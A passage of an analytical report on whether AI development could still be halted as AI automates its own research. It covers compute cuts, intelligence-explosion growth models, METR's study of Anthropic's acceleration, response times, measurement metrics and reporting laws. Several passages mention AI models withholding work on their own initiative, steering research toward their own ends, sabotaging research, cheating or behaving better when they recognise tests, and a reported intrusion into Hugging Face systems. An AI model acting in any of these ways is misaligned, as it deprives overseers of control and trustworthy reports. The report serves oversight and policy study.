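| How the research gets done | Output lost if half the people leave | If nine in ten leave | If everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all of it | 29% | 68% | 100% |
| AI does 99% and can replace people fully | 0.25% | 0.45% | 0.5% |
| A tenth still needs people | 3.4% | 11% | 100% |
| AI and human work are strict complements | 29% | 68% | 100% |

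AI systems could be doing 99% of the work in both the second row and the last, even though staff could stop the work in one case and their absence would make little difference in the other. So the automated share that a company reports, such as the share of code that Claude writes, is weak evidence of whether people are still a brake.

In the third row, a walkout could in principle stop the research, but only if practically all the staff left. If nine in ten left, the company would keep 89% of its output. If half left, 8% more AI labour would make up for the loss. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. Even at the slowest of these rates, the same budget would buy 8% more AI labour after about two weeks.

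The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. If the people who left included the few who best understood a training run, the company could lose much more than these figures suggest, at least for a while.

At AI companies today, human researchers and AI agents are probably closest to strict complements. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human researcher's workday. If those agents could do everything people do, and a day of their work were worth a day of a person's, losing half the researchers would reduce OpenAI's output by less than 4%. The real loss would almost certainly be much larger, because agents still depend on people for direction. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and with half as many people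 to respond, they would presumably wait longer.

This dependence may not last. By the same figure, the sessions could finish up to five times sooner without the waiting, which gives a company a strong reason to remove people from the process. Pistillo and colleagues appeal to Amdahl's law, the principle that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. The faster AI systems do everything else, the larger the share of the total time each remaining human step takes, and a company that keeps those steps risks falling behind competitors that don't.

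### What a cut in compute does

While people do all the research, labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, so halving a company's chips cuts its output by 29%, the same as halving its staff. Under full automation, chips also supply the labour, so halving them halves both *L* and *C*, and output falls by 50%.

This somewhat overstates the effect. A company that loses half its chips has to run fewer automated researchers, but the rest can work as fast and as well as before. Losing some of many parallel workers does less harm than slowing all of them down. According to a rough published estimate, which accounts for this, a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with human researchers and about 3.5 times slower under full automation.

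With a fixed human staff and an exponent of 0.5 on compute, cutting compute to a fifth slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. An exponent of 0.43, based on survey answers, gives 2.0. Under full automation, the cut also removes four fifths of the automated researchers. Their number has an exponent of only 0.25, because each extra parallel worker adds less than the one before, so the slowdown becomes 5^(0.5 + 0.25), or about 3.3. The final estimate is rounded up to 3.5 because automated research would probably depend more heavily on experiments, and because having fewer chips might also slow each automated researcher.

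An analysis from July 2026 considers a tenfold cut, spread evenly over experiments, automated researchers and training runs. It finds that AI progress would be about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 3.5 and 8. Progress at first falls tenfold, because training gets a tenth of the compute. It then partly recovers, as better software gets more out of the remaining chips, and settles at a slowdown *N*:

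*N* = (*m* × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

Here *m* is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β again measures how quickly further progress gets harder. With the illustrative exponent of 0.5, *m* is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If β is 1, close to the average Chan and colleagues use, *N* is about 5.6. When the difficulty of finding new ideas rises very quickly, better software can't make up for the missing chips, and the slowdown stays near the full tenfold.

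For a tenfold cut in computing power, the two estimates are similar for the automated future but differ for the present. The fivefold estimate, scaled up to a tenfold cut, implies that progress would be about 2.7 times slower with human researchers and about 6 times slower under full automation. The July analysis gives about 5 times slower for a cut made two years before AI can fully automate coding, and about 6 times slower for a later cut.

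The likely reason is that they measure different things. The fivefold estimate covers only the search for better algorithms, which people can continue to some extent with few chips. The July analysis covers AI progress as a whole, including the large training runs, which need chips whoever does the research. So control of compute is already a strong brake on overall progress, and automation extends it to the part of the research that used to depend mainly on people. (The exact agreement on 6 is partly luck, and both numbers rest heavily on surveys and the modellers' judgment.)

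On either estimate, automation strengthens the compute brake. This weakens the case that automation puts a halt out of reach, at least for anyone who can control the chips. But a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress about sixfold without halting it. If automated research had made progress ten times as fast as today, progress after the cut would still be about 1.7 times as fast as today. A halt would require taking nearly all the chips away from AI development, or knowing what they were being used for.

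A researcher can stop work without anyone's permission, but the chips belong to AI companies and cloud providers, and only those companies' managers or a government can turn them off. As AI takes over the research, the power to stop it moves from thousands of employees to a much smaller number of executives and officials.

### The people who remain

Having fewer people involved might make a halt easier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few checks on them. But so few people can also agree to stop more easily than thousands can, and they would have no staff who could revolt. OpenAI's board took Sam Altman back as CEO in 2023 because nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. If AI systems had been doing the research, and the board had controlled the chips they ran on, that threat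 would have had almost no force. The board wasn't trying to halt AI, but a board that tried to do so today would face the same problem.

If AI research were automated, the few people left in charge would mostly be those with the most to gain from continuing. To agree on a halt, they would also have to trust their counterparts at other companies to stop, with fewer insiders to reveal cheating. So although automation makes it easier for leaders to halt the research if they want to, it also makes it harder for anyone else to force them to.

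A small number of people could also keep a veto. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have automated decision-making less than any other part of AI research. Senior staff still make the decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as whether to start an expensive training run or deploy a model. If a project needs a person's signature to go ahead, that person can stop it by refusing to sign, even if AI systems do all the other work.

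The strength of that veto depends on why the company needs the signature. If the person has judgment that no AI system can match, the company has to listen or accept worse decisions. If the signature is required only by company policy, the company can change the policy or appoint someone more willing to sign. Most vetoes will probably come to rest on policy alone as AI judgment improves. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing these decisions to AI too, and report that companies expect to run AI research without people by 2027 or 2028.

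Governments could preserve the veto by law. In 2024, scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that AI systems should copy or improve themselves only if people expressly approve it and take part. A rule like this would keep people necessary to this work even if AI systems could do it without them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that approval means nothing unless the people giving it understand the work, and that the volume of AI output could overwhelm them long before it becomes too difficult for experts. A government could still stop the research by telling people who didn't understand it to withhold approval, but those people would be badly placed to notice when it should be stopped.

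AI systems could become a brake if developers trained them to refuse research that makes AI more capable. This would restore something like a researcher's ability to say no, and millions of copies would refuse together. But the developer can remove the refusal with further training, or keep a version without it for internal use. Developers would also find it hard to define what the models should refuse, since fixing a crashed training job or cleaning a dataset can serve safety research as well as more capable models. If a model began to hold back work on its own initiative, its developer would have good reason to treat this as a fault. Pistillo and colleagues list AI agents that steer a company's research towards their own ends among the ways people could lose control of AI.

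Trained refusals would be more useful once the leading developers had agreed to stop, because their customers could otherwise continue the research with models already on sale. Refusals would make this harder, except for anyone who had a copy of a model and could retrain it.

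## How automation speeds up progress and shortens the time for a halt

Any halt takes time to agree on and carry out, and AI models keep improving until it takes effect. Automated research could make them improve much faster through a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones.

Forethought illustrates this loop with an imaginary lab that has a fixed stock of chips and one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the researcher's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is:

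- If it takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three quarters as long.
- If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers and four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

The boundary is at four papers, where every doubling takes two months. In the fast case, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first eight months. That is impossible, so the arithmetic must fail at some point, but the example doesn't show when.

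### The growth law

The same idea can be written as an equation. Let *S* be the level of software, *L* the amount of research labour, *g* the yearly growth rate of *S*, and *k* a constant:

*g* = *k* × *L*^λ × *S*^(−β)

As before, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Chan and colleagues use the same equation, but write *A* for software and *E* for labour.

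Under full automation with fixed chips, labour is proportional to software, since doubling the efficiency of AI models lets a company run twice as many of them. Chan and colleagues treat gains in ability the same way, though they call this assumption "potentially questionable". Putting *S* in place of *L* gives

*g* = *c* × *S*^(λ − β)

where *c* is another constant. If λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* being above 1, growth speeds up as software improves.

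The equation also gives the time this takes. Because *S* itself grows at the rate *g*, the quantity 1/*g* falls by λ − β every year. For growth to reach ten times its starting rate *g*₀, 1/*g* has to fall from 1/*g*₀ to 0.1/*g*₀, which takes

*T* = 0.9 / ((λ − β) × *g*₀) years

Suppose λ − β is 0.5 and software efficiency triples every year, so that *g*₀ is about 1.1. Progress then reaches ten times today's pace after about 1.6 years. At that pace, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months. With those numbers, the formula gives 15 months to reach the tenfold pace. They report about 17 because they add up nine whole doublings instead of solving the equation exactly.

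Most of those 15 months pass before the acceleration becomes dramatic. The pace of progress takes about eight months to double, another five to reach five times today's, and less than two more to reach ten times today's. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence, such as a fivefold pace, would have very little time left to act.

This calculation assumes that progress will be no faster at the moment of full automation than it is today. Forethought expects it to speed up suddenly, because a company would have far more researchers. As a rough guess, the time for efficiency to double could fall from about six months to one or two months.

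If progress starts that fast, software could improve a great deal even with an *r* below 1. In one case from Forethought, the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year, which Forethought puts in the same range as today's yearly gains from software and hardware combined. Progress would fade after that, but the systems would already be extremely capable. If *r* were 3, the next four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

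### How large r is

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues use these figures and take them to suggest radical acceleration after full automation, provided that *r* stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears.

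The estimates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so *r* could easily be below 1 in two of the three subfields. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who publish in a field, which misses anyone who contributes from a neighbouring one. The data also come from years in which compute grew quickly. Some software improvements, including the transformer, help much more at large scale, so some of the gains that appear to come from research may come from having more chips. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

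Other errors could mean that the true *r* is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, though a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

The forecast of 17 months also relies on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is odd if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a model in which λ can't exceed 1. If λ and β were both half as large, their ratio *r* would be the same, so progress would still accelerate. But the rate of acceleration depends on the difference between them, so reaching a tenfold pace would take 30 months instead of 15.

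Nathan Lambert doubts that a single number like *S* describes AI progress well. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert argues that AI is getting better at many separate tasks, each more expensive to solve than the last, and expects it to become reliable at a wide range of them instead of superhuman at a few. β in the growth law already accounts for the rising expense, which stops the acceleration only if it outpaces the growth in research labour. The point about separate tasks is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to weigh gains in efficiency against gains in ability, or how to convert either into a number of researchers. But most AI research is routine, so systems that were merely reliable at many tasks could still take over a lot of it.

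### Whether experiments would run short of compute

A million automated researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion.

The objection holds under a simple analysis. If compute accounts for about two thirds of research output, adding automated researchers to a fixed stock of chips increases only the remaining third. In their post, Ho and Whitfill find that this cuts the effective *r* to about a third, below 1. The equal weights in the walkout formula would roughly halve *r*, to between 0.6 and 0.95, so progress would still fade.

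Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers, and *r* returns to its original value. This argument holds only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers learn little from an experiment unless it is nearly as large as a frontier training run, running more small ones won't help much.

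Whitfill and Wu tested both possibilities using 2014 to 2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can use research labour in place of compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, each needs the other. At 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

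Whitfill and Wu infer σ from prices. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be good substitutes. Measured this way, σ is 2.58, and compute is not much of a bottleneck. But frontier models grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

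The two results lead to opposite forecasts. With σ above 1, an explosion requires only that *r* exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu note that Ege Erdil and colleagues examined this case in 2024 and found an explosion possible, though the evidence was mixed. With σ below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

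Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

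A moderate shortage of compute could rule out an endless explosion in software progress but would still allow very fast progress. Davidson considers a common economic formula in which a parameter ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), or 32 for this value of ρ, and it falls below tenfold if σ is below about 0.77. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of how strict the compute bottleneck is.

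Better researchers could also learn more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run changes the conditions for an explosion only if automated researchers keep getting better at it. *TasteVal* gives some reason to think they might, since it found that models' efficiency with experimental compute has doubled about every three months. But its eight tasks can't show whether lessons from small experiments hold at the frontier.

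### Crowding, leftover tasks and training time

Even with enough chips, a second team can't run an experiment early if it depends on the result of another. Economists have checked growth laws like the one above against growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold when a workforce expands a hundredfold in a year or so. Chan and colleagues cite Philip Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026) for this warning. A company could partly avoid the problem by making its automated researchers smarter or faster instead of more numerous, since a faster researcher finishes a sequence of dependent steps sooner.

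Tasks that only people can do would set a tighter limit. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold pace is out of reach if more than a tenth of the original work still takes as long as it does now. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's code figures. If coding takes half of researchers' time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can only double the amount of code they put to use. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before, so either the rest of their work is not a strict bottleneck or much of the new code isn't worth much.

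People can also move to the tasks that remain. Forethought points out that once AI does 95% of the tasks, human researchers could give the last 5% about twenty times as much effort as today. The extra effort would help more with work that many people can share, such as reviewing code, than with a decision that one person has to make. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an explosion can happen despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. They have no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

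Training runs could be the hardest delay to remove. A frontier run can take three months or more, so if progress were ten times as fast, each new model would have to improve on the last by as much as two and a half years of progress brings today. To get around this, companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, or use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

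The growth law also treats progress as smooth, but in practice a better generation of automated researchers arrives all at once. Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026), cited by Chan and colleagues, analyzes theoretically how the time between rounds of research affects an explosion. If each round takes some minimum time, progress can still accelerate as long as each round brings a larger gain than the last. But it can't become infinite in a few months, because only a few rounds fit in that time.

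### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators did not try unreleased models themselves.

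Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let it place models that the company never released on the same timeline. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could attribute the faster progress to a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, but that the newer internal models make this explanation hard to defend.

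METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. An earlier slow stretch at Anthropic could also make the later rise look larger than it was, and its models are approaching the top scores on many benchmarks.

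The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This judgment also draws on internal evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

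METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

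In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute produces part of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute raises it by 100%. After counting the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the question, because experiments use separate compute.

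Both could be right, since Anthropic might not have added the compute if AI had not produced so many more experiments to run. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for planning a halt because it implies that restricting compute for experiments would undo much of the speed-up, even if the automated researchers kept working.

Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the strongest model available inside the company sped up their work about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Waiting for compute can explain part of the gap between a 12-fold and a twofold speed-up, but under the walkout formula, 12 times the labour would still give about 3.5 times the output. So either the staff overestimate their gains or extra labour adds less than the formula assumes.

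A doubled pace doesn't show that the runaway loop has started. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The growth law above applies when automated researchers replace people, and so far AI mostly helps people work faster. Better tools could have doubled the pace once without raising it further, even with an *r* well below 1. The pace would have to keep rising to distinguish a runaway loop from a one-time gain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a continued rise over the next year.

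### Reaction times at a tenfold pace

When AI progress is faster, AI gets further in the time it takes to pass a law or switch off a data centre, even though that time doesn't increase. At ten times today's pace, each day of delay allows as much progress as ten days do now.

The quickest response on record is a central system, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Legal deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents are longer, at 72 hours for large developers under New York's RAISE Act and 15 days under California's SB 53, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The New York law dates from December 2025 but does not take effect until January 2027, about a year later.

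| Response | Time it takes | Progress in that time at a tenfold pace, measured at today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal stop, once someone orders it | 35 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Incident report in New York | 72 hours | 1 month |
| Incident report in California | 15 days | 5 months |
| METR's study of Anthropic, from start to publication | 12 weeks | More than 2 years |
| New York's law, from passage to taking effect | About 1 year | About 10 years |
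| An arms-control regime | Decades | Centuries |

(The last two rows shouldn't be taken literally, because progress would probably run into some limit first.)

The 35-second stop would still be easily fast enough, but the 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, and someone first has to notice a problem and decide that it justifies stopping. A 72-hour report would arrive in time to be useful if officials could act on it within days. A 15-day report would be late. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, it would double about every two weeks at ten times the pace. By the time the report arrived, training a model of a given ability would take about half as much compute as when the incident happened. A compute limit set before the incident would then allow models that had needed about twice that much compute.

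At a tenfold pace, a study like METR's would be too slow to guide decisions, because the models it described would be behind by more than two years of progress at today's pace when it came out. Progress at that speed would also outrun new legislation and any arms-control regime that states began to build after the acceleration started. On Chan and colleagues' numbers, a law as quick as New York's could just about take effect before progress reached a tenfold pace, but only if legislators passed it on the day research became fully automated.

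Wanting to slow down doesn't immediately slow development either. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow its work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR was then in the middle of its study, and in October it found that Amodei's own company was still improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Governments can shorten some of these delays by making decisions in advance. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and want policymakers to prepare responses beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. For example, a legislature could decide now who may order a halt and on what evidence, so that officials would later need days instead of years to act. An arms-control regime is harder to prepare this way, because rival states have to build ways to check on each other before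 either will rely on them.

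## What outsiders can see of automated research

A legislature can decide in advance what evidence should trigger a halt, but this helps only if officials can see that evidence. They might need to know whether AI systems are taking over the research, whether progress is accelerating, or whether a company has stopped as promised. Checking a promised stop depends mostly on knowing how chips are being used, so it belongs with controls on compute. Outsiders need other evidence to detect automation or acceleration.

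Automation and acceleration don't always go together. A company can speed up because it bought more chips or found a better training method, with people still doing the research. It can also automate a great deal and speed up much less, as Anthropic seems to have done with its code. Outsiders can eventually see acceleration in the models that companies release, but they might not see automation unless the company talks about it.

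### The traces people leave

Human researchers reveal a lot about their work, often without meaning to. A company that wants to expand its research has to recruit, and anyone can read its job adverts and count its employees on LinkedIn. Researchers publish papers and give conference talks, partly to help their careers. They take ideas with them when they change jobs, and some researchers leak information.

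If AI systems did the research inside one company, most of the traces of research that outsiders can now see would fade. The company could double its research workforce without advertising any jobs, by moving chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. Papers and talks would cover only what the company wanted to share, because AI systems don't need publications to advance a career. They also don't leave to join competitors. The remaining human staff could still leak information, but there would be fewer of them and they would know less about the work.

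Headcount could mislead outsiders about how far AI research has been automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human work may become more valuable as AI gets better at assisting with it. A company might therefore keep hiring researchers until AI can do the last few tasks that need them, so outsiders who wait for layoffs as a sign of automation could notice it too late.

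Product releases are the sign of progress that outsiders would be most likely to keep seeing, since companies need revenue, but they come late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If progress were ten times faster, six weeks would bring more than a year of progress at today's rate. A company could also hold a model back for longer if it was worth more for doing research than as a product.

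Buying the released model doesn't tell an outsider much about how the company uses it internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. The internal version may also be able to read the company's code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Outsiders can easily spot large data centres, but they can't easily tell whether the chips inside are running automated researchers or answering customers' questions.

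Well-informed outsiders have already misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz reports that the team at METR, which publishes the standard estimates of time horizons, did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Fourteen possible measurements

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving and how well people still oversee the research.

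| What it measures | Who has the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems' scores on research tasks | Companies; outsiders can test released models | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and the answers may be in the training data |
| How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the choice of tasks and on how skilled the people are |
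| How often a company's checks catch an AI system told to sabotage research | The company | A system that follows orders to sabotage may behave unlike one that does so unprompted |
| How often models misbehave in tests, for example by cheating | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Companies; outsiders can estimate it | The fall may have little to do with automation |
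| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | The company | People misjudge their speed and forget tasks they no longer do |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | The company | Staff may play down AI's part |
| How researchers spend their time | The company | A change in priorities can look like automation |
| The share of AI output with defects, by how closely people reviewed it | The company | It counts only defects that someone finds |
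| Incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research | The company | It misses systems that avoid detection |
| The number of researchers and the spread in their performance | The company; outsiders can estimate the number | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
| How compute divides among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | The company; outsiders can make rough estimates from spending | Customer demand and efficiency gains also change the division |
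| Compute's share of research spending | The company | Dearer chips or a bigger training run also raise it |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | The company | Staff may make exceptions or approve everything |

How a company divides its compute between internal use and customers is probably the best sign of automation on this list. A company that hands its research to AI systems needs compute to run them, so its internal use of AI should grow faster than its customers' use. Companies already track compute closely for their budgets. But competitors could learn a lot from the figure about a company's resources and productivity, and in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing even the compute used for their main training runs. Compute's share of research spending is less sensitive and can be calculated with ordinary accounting, but it is much easier to misread.

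The most direct measure of acceleration is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. It doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to AI. It can also miss a plateau, since the compute needed to reach 50% on a benchmark could keep falling while the best score any model can get stays at 75%.

Even accurate figures might give little warning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues caution that many of their metrics record automation after it has happened, and that automating one last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes ten times as fast. At 95%, it goes twenty times as fast, though AI's share has risen by only five percentage points.

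Companies would collect most of this data themselves, and they could understate automation if they feared government intervention. The paper suggests that independent organisations corroborate the figures, and that companies be allowed to report the most sensitive ones to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat internal use of AI models nearly the same way, according to Kwon and Casper, who compared the rules as they stood in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must review these assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. They must also send regulators a confidential summary of the assessments every three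 months and state in incident reports whether an incident involved internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". A company can move a model gradually from experiments into daily work, so there may be no clear point at which extensive use begins. Regulators receive summaries instead of test results and cannot independently check them. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report, so a long series of small changes might never qualify.

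Three months is also a long time between summaries if progress is fast. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it improves by about 60% between summaries. At ten times that pace, it would improve about a hundredfold.

These laws cover catastrophic risk, which leaves a larger gap for detecting automation. A developer could apparently comply without telling anyone how much of its research AI does or how fast its algorithms are improving. Chan and colleagues want standard reports to include both, along with how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and automated researchers. Economists need that spending breakdown to estimate the returns to research effort, and those estimates would help show whether a runaway loop is likely.

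California's law protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for critical safety risks, which probably leaves out many of the researchers who would see automation happening. New York's law has no equivalent protection, though it requires large developers to register, which California's doesn't.

It isn't settled whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper think this probably includes internal deployment. They also think that a company developing commercial models shouldn't be able to use the Act's exemption for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the Act covers internal deployment as an open question and sets out arguments on both sides.

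Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to learn little about a model that stays inside the company. Detailed reports on a model's abilities are due when the company places it on the market. Before then, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

Incident reporting can alert regulators when something goes wrong, but it doesn't cover research that accelerates without an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office when its models broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

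A regulator with strong powers could still have trouble knowing which developers to investigate. A proposed US federal law would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and models, but they would first have to know that the developer had a system worth examining. This is a bigger problem with companies that nobody is watching than with Anthropic or OpenAI, which are widely known to be at the frontier.

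### What Anthropic let METR publish

Companies are required to report so little that the public depends heavily on what they choose to show. As late as October 2026, the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) called a report on companies' efforts to build self-improving AI "a rare look".

Anthropic has published more than most, but its public statements have still left out important details. Its public risk report in August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in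 the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, but it hid how close the company was to an important threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, that threshold is fitting two years of earlier AI progress into one.

METR's later study of the acceleration had the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing.

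Outsiders still can't check the conclusion. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Other experts might have read it differently.

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could help other developers. That reason is self-serving but hard to dismiss, since a competitor could use detailed evidence of what speeds up AI research to speed up its own. Publishing all of it could worsen the acceleration that the study was meant to measure. This is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government that can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see the full report, and backs a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

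Anthropic also limited what METR could look at. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

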